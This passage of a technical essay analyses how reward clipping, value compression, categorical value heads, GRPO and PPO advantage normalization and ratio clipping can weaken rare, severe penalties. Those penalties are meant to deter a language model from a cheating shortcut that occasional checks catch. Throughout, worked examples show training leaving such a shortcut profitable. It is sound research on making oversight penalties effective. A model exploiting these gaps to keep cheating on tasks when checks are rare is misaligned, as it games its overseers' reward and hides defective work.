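where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the standard program does this without subtracting the mean, and that it also clips rewards, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10. *Action Guidance* (2020) describes the clipping as the step after the scaling. The practice persists: *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) uses the formula above with a range of −10 to 10.

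Division alone preserves the deterrent because it shrinks gain and penalty by the same factor, but clipping can weaken it. If every episode takes the shortcut, with q = 0.01 and F = 200, the standard deviation is 19.9 and a caught shortcut scales to −10.0, at the edge of the wider range. The narrower range clips it to −5, equivalent to an original reward of −99.5. The shortcut's expected value is then 0.99 − 0.995 = −0.005, which leaves almost no deterrent.

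With q = 0.0001 and F = 20,000, the penalty for a caught shortcut scales to −100, and the wider range clips it to −10. That is −2,000 in original units, so the shortcut is still worth +0.80 on average. For rare, large penalties, the scaled size is about 1/√q, whatever F is. Raising F still helps because it increases the standard deviation, which lowers the clipping floor in original units. But at this checking rate, F has to exceed about 100,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable, ten times the value needed without clipping.

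The range also tightens as the model takes the shortcut less often, because penalties become rarer in the statistics and the standard deviation falls. With q = 0.01, F = 200 and a range of ±10, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2 when the model takes the shortcut in 1% of episodes. The lowest reward allowed is then about −20 in original units, and the shortcut is worth +0.79. If the statistics follow the current policy closely, training pushes the model away from the shortcut when it is common and back toward it when it is rare. The two effects balance when the model takes the shortcut in about a quarter of episodes. Statistics that cover the whole training run would respond more slowly.

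### Compressing large values

Another way to tame large values is to pass them through a curve that flattens as they grow. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, objected that clipping leaves an agent indifferent between knocking down one bowling pin and knocking down all ten. They left the rewards unclipped and trained a DQN-style network to predict compressed action values, using

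h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.01x.

The small linear term limits how steep the inverse of h can get. To form a value target, the agent converts its prediction for the next state back to ordinary units, adds the reward, and compresses the sum again. With this and other changes, including demonstrations by human players, the agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games.

Pohlen and colleagues prove that the method preserves the best policy when each action always has the same result. In that case the network learns h of the true value, and because h is increasing, the best action has the highest prediction. The proof fails when outcomes are random, because the network learns the average of the compressed outcomes, which generally differs from the compressed value of the average outcome.

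A rare penalty is the kind of case in which the two differ widely. Leaving out the linear term, h(1) = 0.414 and h(−199) = −13.14. The network learns

0.99 × 0.414 + 0.01 × (−13.14) = 0.279,

and converting this back gives 1.279² − 1 = +0.63. The true average is −1. Honest work stays at 0, so the agent prefers the shortcut. Restoring the linear term changes the figure only to +0.59.

Unlike clipping, compression sets no ceiling, so a large enough F still deters. Without the linear term, F has to exceed about 1,765 at q = 0.01 and about 17 million at q = 0.0001. If the agent averaged the true rewards, 100 and 10,000 would be enough. The required penalty grows roughly with 1/q², so halving the checking rate means quadrupling the penalty, not doubling it as in Becker's exchange. The linear term matters more at low checking rates. At q = 0.0001, it reduces the required penalty from about 17 million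 to about 364,000.

*General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar reversal with rare gains and a related curve. One action leads to a state worth 1. The other leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p, and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. The gamble is worth twice as much on average, but the agent can prefer the sure thing when p is small. With p = 0.01 and a square-root curve, the transformed values are 0.41 for the sure thing and 0.13 for the gamble. Such an agent avoids risk when the rare outcome is a gain and, because the curve treats gains and losses symmetrically, accepts risk when the rare outcome is a loss. It therefore responds to a rare penalty like Becker's risk-seeking offender, who is deterred more by frequent punishment than by severe punishment.

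### Categorical value predictions

A logarithm compresses even more strongly than a square root. DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind program, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its compressing function as

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

A network trained on squared errors after this transformation would value the shortcut at +0.88. At q = 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed about 6 × 10²⁹ for the network to value honest work more highly. Because rewards and returns can be random, DreamerV3 uses a categorical prediction for them, which avoids this problem.

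A categorical value function outputs a probability for each of several fixed values, called bins. If a target falls between two bins, the program splits the target's weight between them so that their weighted average equals the target. Training adjusts the probabilities to match how often each outcome occurs. In the running example, the network learns to put 99% of its probability around 1 and 1% around −199. DreamerV3 spaces the bins exponentially but averages them in ordinary units, so the prediction is −1, the true average.

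The size of the penalty hardly affects the training step. The gradient for each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the target weight, which always lies between −1 and 1. A penalty of 1,000,000 therefore causes no larger an error at the output than a penalty of 1, but its full value is still used when the program averages the bins. The network still has to train on enough penalties to learn that 1% of shortcuts lead to one.

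The order of averaging and converting back matters. Luo describes a categorical value function in another program, Disco103, that compresses the target with a curve like Pohlen's, averages the bins on the compressed scale, and then converts the average back. This recovers any single target exactly, but averaging over random outcomes reintroduces the bias, and the shortcut's estimated value is again about +0.63.

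Bins also cover a limited range, and values outside it count as the nearest endpoint. This can cap a penalty even when the reward is not clipped. If evenly spaced bins run from −300 to 300, a penalty of 20,000 counts as about 300, and the shortcut is then worth +0.97 at q = 0.0001. Disco103's default range is also ±300, but on the compressed scale, which corresponds to about ±58,700 in ordinary units. DreamerV3's bins reach about ±485 million, so a penalty of 1,000,000 is within their range.

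DreamerV3 may also reduce the problem of rare penalties, because its policy learns from predicted rewards. If nothing the agent observes reveals whether a check will catch it, the reward model can only predict the average reward. Each imagined shortcut would then earn −1, as if a mild penalty followed every time.

### Percentile scaling and DreamerV3's devices in PPO

DreamerV3 also rescales its policy updates, but not by the standard deviation. It takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch and keeps a moving average S of the distance between them. The policy update then uses

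(R − V) / max(1, S),

where R is the estimated return. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles because a few extreme returns would otherwise shrink all the others. The minimum divisor of 1 prevents the program from magnifying noise when returns are small.

A penalty that appears in fewer than 5% of returns falls below the 5th percentile and does not affect S. If a model takes the shortcut half the time, with q = 0.01, almost all returns are 0 or 1 and S is 1. The return from a caught shortcut stays at −199, and a penalty of 1,000,000 would also keep its full size. Dividing by the standard deviation would shrink both to about −14. More frequent penalties affect S. If every episode takes the shortcut, with q = 0.1 and F = 20, the 5th percentile is −19, S is 20, and the return from a caught shortcut scales to about −1. Percentile scaling therefore preserves rare penalties better than common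 ones, with the drawback that it allows the large updates that other methods suppress.

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these techniques help PPO. They added symlog predictions, categorical values, percentile scaling and several other features, first all together and then one at a time, and trained agents on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. PPO with the full set performed about as well as ordinary PPO when Atari rewards were clipped. Without clipping, ordinary PPO did worse, and the full set recovered most of the loss but remained slightly behind PPO with clipping. On the control tasks, where returns already lay between 0 and 1,000, the full set did worse than ordinary PPO.

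Symlog predictions had by far the largest effect. Percentile scaling helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it. Sullivan and colleagues found that it worked best alongside PPO's usual advantage normalization, which divides by a standard deviation. Categorical values made PPO worse, even when combined with the other techniques. Very wide bin ranges seemed to harm learning, possibly because fewer bins covered the values that occurred.

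The logarithm helped PPO the most, which is awkward for a designer who relies on rare penalties, because it undervalues them the most when the program averages on the compressed scale. This bias does less harm in PPO than in DQN, because the sampled reward enters the advantage directly and a biased value estimate mainly affects penalties that arrive late. The method that can remove the bias lowered the scores. But those scores measure success at games and control tasks, so they don't show how well either method would teach an agent to avoid a rare, severe penalty.

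## Normalizing advantages in PPO and GRPO

PopArt and its relatives rescale what the value function learns. Most programs that train language models also rescale the advantage, which multiplies the policy update directly. PPO does this separately for each minibatch:

Â = (A − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

As in reward scaling, ε only prevents division by zero. The normalized advantage Â of an action depends on the other advantages in its minibatch.

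Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a 2024 method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies the same formula to much smaller sets. It omits PPO's value network, which takes a lot of computation to train for large language models, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the conventional group size as 8 or 16.

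### A cap that depends only on the number of values

Dividing by the standard deviation limits how far any single value can stand out. Suppose one of n values lies a distance D below the mean. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations add up to D. Their squares add up to at least D²/(n − 1), the total they reach when all of them are equal. The variance s² is the average of all n squared deviations, so

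s² ≥ (D² + D²/(n − 1)) / n = D²/(n − 1).

So D/s is at most √(n − 1). This is Samuelson's inequality. Some programs use the sample formula for the standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n. The bound is then (n − 1)/√n, which is slightly lower.

| Values normalized together (n) | Cap, √(n − 1) | Cap with the sample formula |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 |
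| 1,024 | 31.98 | 31.97 |

The size of the penalty does not change the lower limit on the advantage. In a group of eight, even a penalty of 1,000,000 cannot produce an advantage below −2.65, and a penalty of 1 is enough to reach −2.65 if the other seven rewards are equal.

The cap is higher when more answers are normalized together. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used 8 answers to each of 64 to 1,024 questions, or 512 to 8,192 answers per batch. If each batch were normalized with a single mean and standard deviation, the cap would range from about 23 for the smallest batch to 91 for the largest.

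### One caught answer in a group of eight

The cap limits the penalty, but the division also affects the other answers in the group. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths question. Four are right and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and the last earns −F because a check detects cheating.

| F | Group mean | Standard deviation | Right answer | Wrong answer | Caught answer | Gap between right and wrong |
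|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.70 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | −0.75 | 3.53 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | −12 | 33.3 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | −125,000 | 331,000 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.000003 |

Raising F from 1 to 100 strengthens the push against the caught answer by about a third, but shrinks the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers by 98%. With F at 100, the model learns almost nothing about mathematics from the group, only that the caught answer was worse than the rest.

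Wrong answers also end up with a positive advantage once F exceeds 4, because the group's mean then falls below zero. This comes from subtracting the mean and does little harm on average. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group's mean is the same as comparing each answer with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. Such a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. This argument doesn't apply to the division, which changes how much the whole group counts.

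### One divisor or several

Dividing every gain and penalty by the same number, as PopArt does once its scale has settled, preserves the balance between them. Dividing caught and uncaught shortcuts by different numbers, as GRPO does, can destroy it. Take the running example with q = 0.01 and F = 200, and a group of eight answers of which four take the shortcut. In 96% of such groups, the check catches nobody. The rewards are then four 1s and four 0s, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In most of the remaining groups, it catches one shortcut, and the standard deviation jumps to 66. Leaving the means aside, the shortcut is worth roughly

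0.99 × 1/0.5 − 0.01 × 199/66 = 1.98 − 0.03 = +1.95.

The 99 gains double in size, while the one loss that should outweigh them shrinks to 3. Increasing F does not help, because the second divisor increases in proportion.

A set large enough to contain several caught shortcuts avoids most of the problem, because gains and penalties are then divided by the same number. The next table gives the average push on the one-parameter model of the plain update, as a multiple of the learning rate and before any ratio clipping or changes by the optimizer. Exactly half the answers in each set take the shortcut, and a positive number means training favours it. Without division, the push is −0.25 for every set size.

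| Answers normalized together | Chance that the set contains no penalty | Average push with division |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | +0.47 |
| 64 | 72% | +0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | −0.012 |

With 1,024 answers, the push has the right sign but is small, because the typical divisor is about 14. With 64 answers, it has the wrong sign, and even an infinite penalty would only lower it from +0.35 to +0.34. Even 1,024 answers are too few if the designer moves to the last row of Becker's exchange, with q = 0.0001 and F = 20,000. Then 95% of sets contain no penalty, and the push is +0.47. PopArt's running statistics had a similar problem when penalties were too rare to keep the scale steady.

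In PPO, the effect of normalization on a penalty depends on the size of the minibatch used to compute the standard deviation, relative to how often penalties occur. A designer who relies on rare checks would want nearly every minibatch to contain at least a few caught violations. In GRPO, groups of eight answers are too small for this at low checking rates.

### How a tiny penalty becomes a large one

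Normalization also magnifies small penalties. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and earn 0, but one also loses 0.001 for bad formatting. With ε at one millionth, that answer's advantage is −2.64, almost the same as if it had lost 1,000,000. The other seven each get an advantage of +0.38, even though they are also wrong.

The effect of a small penalty therefore depends on the other rewards in the group. In a group with four right answers, three wrong ones and one wrong answer that loses 0.1, the penalty lowers that answer's advantage by only 0.19 relative to the other wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong and one loses 0.1, the penalty lowers its advantage by about 3.02 relative to the others. A designer who chose 0.1 to make formatting matter a tenth as much as correctness would get that ratio in the first group but not in the second.

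In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026), an independent researcher, studied the effects of such amplification by training language-model agents with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, so at first most attempts received nothing. To give the agent something to learn from, Wang added a small reward for predicting what it would observe next. The program scored each prediction between 0 and 1, and the added reward was λ times the change in that score from one step to the next. With λ = 0.1, these rewards could add at most 0.1 to an attempt, compared with 10 for completing the task.

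The small size offered no protection. If every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same constant C for all, and attempt i earns C + λsᵢ, where sᵢ is its total change in prediction score. Subtracting the mean removes C. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is λ times the standard deviation of s, removes λ:

Â = λ(sᵢ − mean(s)) / (λ × std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s).

Wang tested this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the amplified advantages reached magnitudes between 7 and 9, with no trend across coefficients, and the agent's success rate ended at 1% or less. An agent trained without the prediction reward reached 49.5%.

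Advantages of 7 to 9 would have been impossible if the program had normalized four attempts at a time, because the cap for four values is 1.5 under the sample formula. Wang found that the software instead pooled every step of every attempt. Four attempts of up to 50 steps produce up to 200 values, so the cap can be as high as about 14. Finding the cap in a particular system therefore requires knowing what the program counts as one value.

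With a model of 4 billion parameters, the success rate rose to 34.4% by training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By then, the agent predicted its observations perfectly and let every attempt run to the 50-step limit. The title alludes to the puzzle of why a mind that minimizes surprise would not retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

Removing the division but still subtracting the mean brought the success rate to 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward itself contributed nothing. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, though the success rate ended at only 39.6%. Removing the division after the collapse did not help, because by then the agent had no successes to learn from.

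Most of these runs used a single random seed and a quarter of the usual training budget, so differences of a few points between them mean little. But the fall from about 50% to zero is far too large to be noise, and it recurred at three model sizes and three group sizes.

The added signal was a reward, but the algebra is the same for a penalty. All of Wang's agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. When every attempt in a group fails and this penalty accounts for most of the differences in reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size too. The baseline agents were trained with both the penalty and the division and did not collapse, probably because agents can avoid the penalty by issuing valid commands, which does not interfere with the task. An enlarged penalty does harm when the easiest way to avoid it draws the agent away from the task.

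### The size of an update from one group

When a verifier marks answers simply right or wrong, the effect of the division has an exact form. Bay and Yearick call it the group-standard-deviation identity. Suppose k of G answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is k/G, and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The normalized advantage is (G − k)/(Gσ) for a right answer and −k/(Gσ) for a wrong one. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. The group's update is the average of each answer's advantage times its gradient:

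g = [k × (G − k)/(Gσ) × s₊ − (G − k) × k/(Gσ) × s₋] / G = k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s₊ − s₋).

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², this simplifies to

g = σ × (s₊ − s₋).

The update points from the wrong answers toward the right ones, and its strength is the group's standard deviation, σ. Without the division by σ, the strength would be σ². In a group of eight, an even split gives a strength of 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it, while a single right answer gives 0.33 with it and 0.11 without it. The division therefore raises the weight of lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones. A group in which all answers are right or all are wrong gives no update, with or without the division. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would give no update on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured success rates. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples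 new questions to replace them.

The identity also holds for penalties. When a group has only two outcomes, normalization rescales the gap between their rewards to the same width for a given split of answers, so the size of the penalty has no effect. If seven answers earn 1 and one earns −F, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65 for every positive F.

It also explains the limit in the table of eight answers. Once F is very large, the difference between 1 and 0 is negligible, and the group effectively has two outcomes, caught and not caught. The update is then 0.33 times the contrast between the average of the seven other answers and the caught one.

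### The dispute over the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake. When the model solves a question nearly always or nearly never, the rewards for that question have a low standard deviation, so the division gives the question extra weight. Reinforcement learning usually normalizes over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

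If the model solves a question with probability p, then for large groups GRPO divides the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)). So raising the success rate on a question from 5% to 6% counts about 2.3 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work.

In experiments with a small model, Dr. GRPO was as accurate as GRPO and produced shorter wrong answers. But it also removed the division by the length of each answer, which, according to the same analysis, caused the growing length. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone. Wang's runs without a prediction reward isolate that effect better. In the final evaluation, the agent trained without dividing by the standard deviation completed 57.9% of the tasks,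 compared with an average of 44.1% for three agents trained with it, although the first figure comes from a single run.

Others defend the division as a way of choosing the right step size. A program can take longer steps without overshooting where the curvature is low, meaning that the gradient changes slowly as the parameters move. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove for a simplified model that the curvature for each question is at most proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to the low-variance questions, where they are safer. Their guarantee of faster learning applies when the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation can never exceed 0.5.

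Their experiments partly support the argument. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's standard deviation beat no division by about 3 percentage points on easier questions and 7 on harder ones after 300 steps, though the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's and not dividing at all performed about equally well. Ge and colleagues had expected this because few questions with differing variances were left to learn from.

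This theory assumes rewards of 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover a penalty of −F. It also divides by a question's true standard deviation, which is the same whether or not a check catches a shortcut. With F = 200 and half the answers taking the shortcut, the true standard deviation is about 14, and always dividing by 14 would preserve the deterrent. In practice, GRPO estimates the standard deviation from the eight answers sampled for the question, so catching an answer changes the number its own penalty is divided by.

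In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to this dependence and prove that the normalized advantage is biased because the reward in the numerator also affects the standard deviation in the denominator. The bias is modest for right-or-wrong rewards, but for a rare, severe penalty it is large enough to reverse the update. When outcomes are random, the bias can also make a model's forecasts overconfident.

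Hu and colleagues also warn that the advantage can "explode" when all rewards in a small group are nearly equal. By Samuelson's inequality, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. But normalization multiplies small differences in reward by a factor that grows as the rewards get closer together, and only ε limits that factor.

That factor can do harm when the small differences between rewards are mostly error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each reward as the answer's true quality plus random error. If eight answers are about equally good, most of the variation between their scores is error, and the division enlarges it to the same scale as real differences in quality. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with scores from a reward model, dropping the division raised its length-adjusted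 win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares chatbot answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics, where a program could verify the answers exactly, dropping it made little difference.

By this standard, a rare check makes the reward noisy even if the check is always correct, because two identical shortcuts can receive rewards of 1 and −199 depending only on which one the program happened to check.

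Another way to reduce noise is to train only on questions whose answers differ clearly in reward. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that questions with almost no variation in reward still produced sizeable gradients with almost no useful signal. They rank questions by the variance of their rewards and keep the highest-ranked ones that together make up a chosen share of the total variance. This helped in their tasks, but a severe penalty would make the filter discard useful questions. Among 64 questions with eight right-or-wrong answers each, a single reward of −199 would account for more than 99% of the total variance, so a filter set to keep 90% would discard every other question.

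### Batch-wide division and current practice

REINFORCE++, a method from Hu and colleagues, replaces the group's standard deviation with that of the whole batch, typically 1,024 answers or more. One version samples a single answer per question and also subtracts the batch's mean. Another, meant for harder reasoning tasks, samples several answers per question, subtracts each group's own mean and then normalizes over the batch. The second version is useful for penalties because it compares each answer with others to the same question but uses the same divisor for all gains and penalties in the batch. With 128 groups of eight, its largest possible advantage is about 30, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

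Hu and colleagues report better results with REINFORCE++ than with GRPO on several tests. In one, they trained models on only 30 competition problems. The model trained with GRPO then solved 95% of those problems but none of the following year's on the first try, while the model trained with REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. In a task where a model uses Python to solve maths problems, the version with group means averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO. The first test is very small, and in the second the method also changed another part of the objective, so neither measures the effect of the divisor alone.

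*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques on Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, varied the divisor more directly. On easy questions, almost all answers soon became correct, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell and dividing by it destabilized training. Skipping the division helped. On hard questions, where rewards stayed varied, skipping it made little difference. The most robust combination was subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

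Two teams doing large-scale training made a similar choice with less conviction. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral compared dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group, dividing by that of the minibatch, and not dividing at all, and found no significant difference. Mistral chose the minibatch, citing the extra weight that group-wise division gives to easy and hard questions. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also found that the three options performed similarly, and adopted batch-wide division because it was marginally better. They used it in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

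Practice still varies in 2026. Ge and colleagues call GRPO, with its group-wise division, the "de facto standard" for training language models to reason, and researchers use it as the baseline for most new methods. Batch-wide division and no division are also established. A system described only as "GRPO" may use any of the three, and in some software a single setting switches between them.

The choice makes little difference in these comparisons, but they used right-or-wrong mathematics, which could hardly have shown what happens with a large penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a group of eight is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the answers get the same reward. With 16 answers, it is between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the relative weight of two groups by at most a factor of about two. A single caught shortcut with F = 200 raises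 the standard deviation of a group of eight from 0.5 to 66, a factor of more than 130.

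## How far one batch can lower the probability of a punished action

Normalization limits the size of a caught shortcut's advantage. PPO and GRPO also limit how far an advantage of any size can move the policy before the program collects new episodes. Once an action's probability has changed by a set fraction, usually 20%, their ratio clipping removes the incentive to move it further, however large the penalty.

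### PPO's clipped objective

Let ρ be an action's probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the program collected the batch. For an action with advantage Â, PPO tries to increase

min(ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × Â),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end. Where the first term is smaller, the gradient is the plain policy-gradient push multiplied by ρ. Where the second is smaller, the objective is constant and the gradient is zero. The two terms are equal between 0.8 and 1.2, which leaves four cases outside the range:

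| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Push on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2 × Â | None |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | ρ × Â | Up, at less than 0.8 of the usual strength |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8 × Â | None |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | ρ × Â | Down, with a strength that grows with ρ |

The rule lets a program take many gradient steps on one batch without ruining the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping range and −0.39 without clipping, mainly because the unclipped version did far worse than random on one task.

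Once a batch has lowered the probability of a punished action by 20%, the action's gradient vanishes, whether F was 2 or 1,000,000. The next batch can lower the remaining probability by another 20%. At that rate, going from 0.5 to one in a million takes ln(500,000)/ln(1.25), or about 59 batches.

The most one batch can change an action's probability shrinks as that probability falls. *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the probability capacity. An action with a probability of 0.5 can lose 0.1 in one batch, but an action at 0.01 can lose only 0.002. Penalties can therefore change behavior more than rewards when violations are common. If a model does honest work 1% of the time, rewarding that work can raise its probability to 1.2% in one batch. Punishing the shortcut it takes the other 99% of the time can lower the shortcut's probability to 79%, which raises honest work to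 21%.

### What the limit does to a rare penalty

Ratio clipping also changes how gains and penalties add up. In the earlier batch of 200 episodes, the check catches one of 100 shortcuts and F = 200. While ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, the one penalty outweighs the 99 gains, so the probability falls. Below 0.8, the caught shortcut contributes no gradient, but the other 99 still raise the probability because their advantage is positive and their ratio is low. If the program keeps taking small steps on this batch, the probability settles at 80% of its old value, and it would settle there even with a penalty of 1,000,000. In a batch without a caught shortcut, the probability rises to 120% of its old value.

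In this example F determines only the direction of the change, so the outcome depends on how many batches contain a penalty. At a checking rate of 0.01 and 200 episodes per batch, the shortcut stops becoming rarer once the model takes it in about 30% of episodes. At this break-even rate, 55% of batches contain no penalty, and the increases in probability from those batches cancel the decreases from the rest. With 1,024 episodes per batch, the break-even rate is about 6%. A larger penalty does not lower either break-even rate. In practice the rates are probably lower, because most programs stop after a few passes over each batch, before gains of 1 have moved the probability by 20%.

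### Where the limit fails to hold

The limit does not apply to the first step on a new batch, because ρ is still exactly 1 for every action. In the one-parameter example, a single caught shortcut with F = 200 lowered the shortcut's probability from 50% to 27% in one step, a ratio of 0.54. PPO's objective has the same gradient at that point and would produce the same step. In practice, normalized advantages and the optimizer, usually Adam, keep the first step much smaller.

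Later steps can overshoot too. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. A clipped action contributes no gradient, but its probability depends on parameters that also affect other actions. If the gradients from those actions point the same way, they move the clipped action's ratio further outside the range. Momentum, the share of earlier gradients that many optimizers carry over into later steps, can do the same. In a count over a million samples, the conditions for such a further push held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. One remedy they propose, "rollback", reverses the slope of the objective outside the range, so that the gradient moves the ratio back toward it.

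The limit has a bigger gap for language models, because it applies to each token separately. If one batch makes each token of a 100-token answer 20% less likely, the whole answer becomes about five billion times less likely (0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). The figure of 59 batches therefore applies only to a choice that depends on one token. But making one exact answer unlikely does not remove the behaviour, because a model can usually write the same shortcut in many other ways.

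GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole answer instead, within a much narrower range. With the lower limit of 0.9997 that Fan and colleagues used, a 100-token answer can lose 3% of its probability per batch and would need about 437 batches to fall from 0.5 to one in a million. A 1,000-token answer can lose 26% per batch and would need about 44 batches.

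### A punished action whose probability has risen

PPO does not limit the push against an action that has a negative advantage but has become more likely since the program collected the batch. Other examples in the batch may have raised its probability, or the episode may come from an older policy. If the probability has gone from 0.001 to 0.04, the ratio is 40 and the push is 40 times as strong as it would be if the probability had not changed.

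Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem at Tencent while training an agent to play the video game Honor of Kings. They used 18,000 processor cores for each character, and many episodes came from policies that differed considerably from the current one. Their remedy, dual clipping, changes the objective for negative advantages to

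max(min(ρ × Â, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × Â), c × Â), with c = 3.

The objective is constant above a ratio of 3, so the gradient there is zero. The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but Ye and colleagues did not report a run without dual clipping, so its contribution is unknown.

Dual clipping drops an excessive push altogether. If a punished action has become four times as likely, the penalty has no direct effect on its probability, however large F is, until the ratio falls below 3 or the program collects a new batch.

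In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) argue that the gap matters more in GRPO, where tokens from sound reasoning share the negative advantage of a failed answer. In their runs, only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40. For negative advantages, they lowered the upper limit on the ratio from dual clipping's 3 to 1.2. They also stopped reinforcing rewarded tokens whose ratio had fallen below 0.8. For a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the objective is −5 under PPO, −3 under dual clipping and −1.2 under their rule.

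They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each rule and tested it on three sets of competition mathematics, with 64 answers per problem:

| Rule | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 61.1% |
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| GRPO with dual clipping, c = 3 | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| Upper limit of 1.2 for negative advantages only | 37.7% | 67.2% |
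| Both of Liu and Chen's changes | 38.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement thus came from limiting the push against punished tokens. Liu and Chen conclude that having some finite limit matters more than its exact value, but their results suggest otherwise. A limit of 3 did not raise average accuracy, and a limit of 1.3 made the model's output nearly as uniform as under plain GRPO. They used one random seed and two small models from the same family, and the advantage over DAPO, which has no such limit, was not statistically significant.

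Liu and Chen's rule also drops the outer minimum from PPO's objective. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2019 with very poor results. Without the minimum, an action whose probability has moved more than 20% in the wrong direction loses the gradient that would bring it back. Liu and Chen's policies moved much less within a batch, which may explain why dropping the minimum did no harm.

Agents that learn from old episodes can have the opposite problem, in which clipping cancels a penalty before training on it begins. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains web-browsing agents while other copies keep collecting episodes. If a punished action has already become 25% less likely since the agent produced the episode, ρ starts at 0.75 and ordinary clipping gives the penalty no gradient. The paper therefore measures the allowed change from the policy at the start of the current update,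 which roughly halved the rate of clipping. It also provides a version with dual clipping.

The usual multi-step form of GRPO can also weaken a penalty, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its number of steps. In one experiment, failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so each step of a failed attempt got about 2.4 times less weight than each step of a successful one. Dividing by a constant instead left the success rate about the same and made attempts shorter. A violation spread over many steps would similarly be penalized less per step under the usual division.

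### Why the last violations disappear slowly

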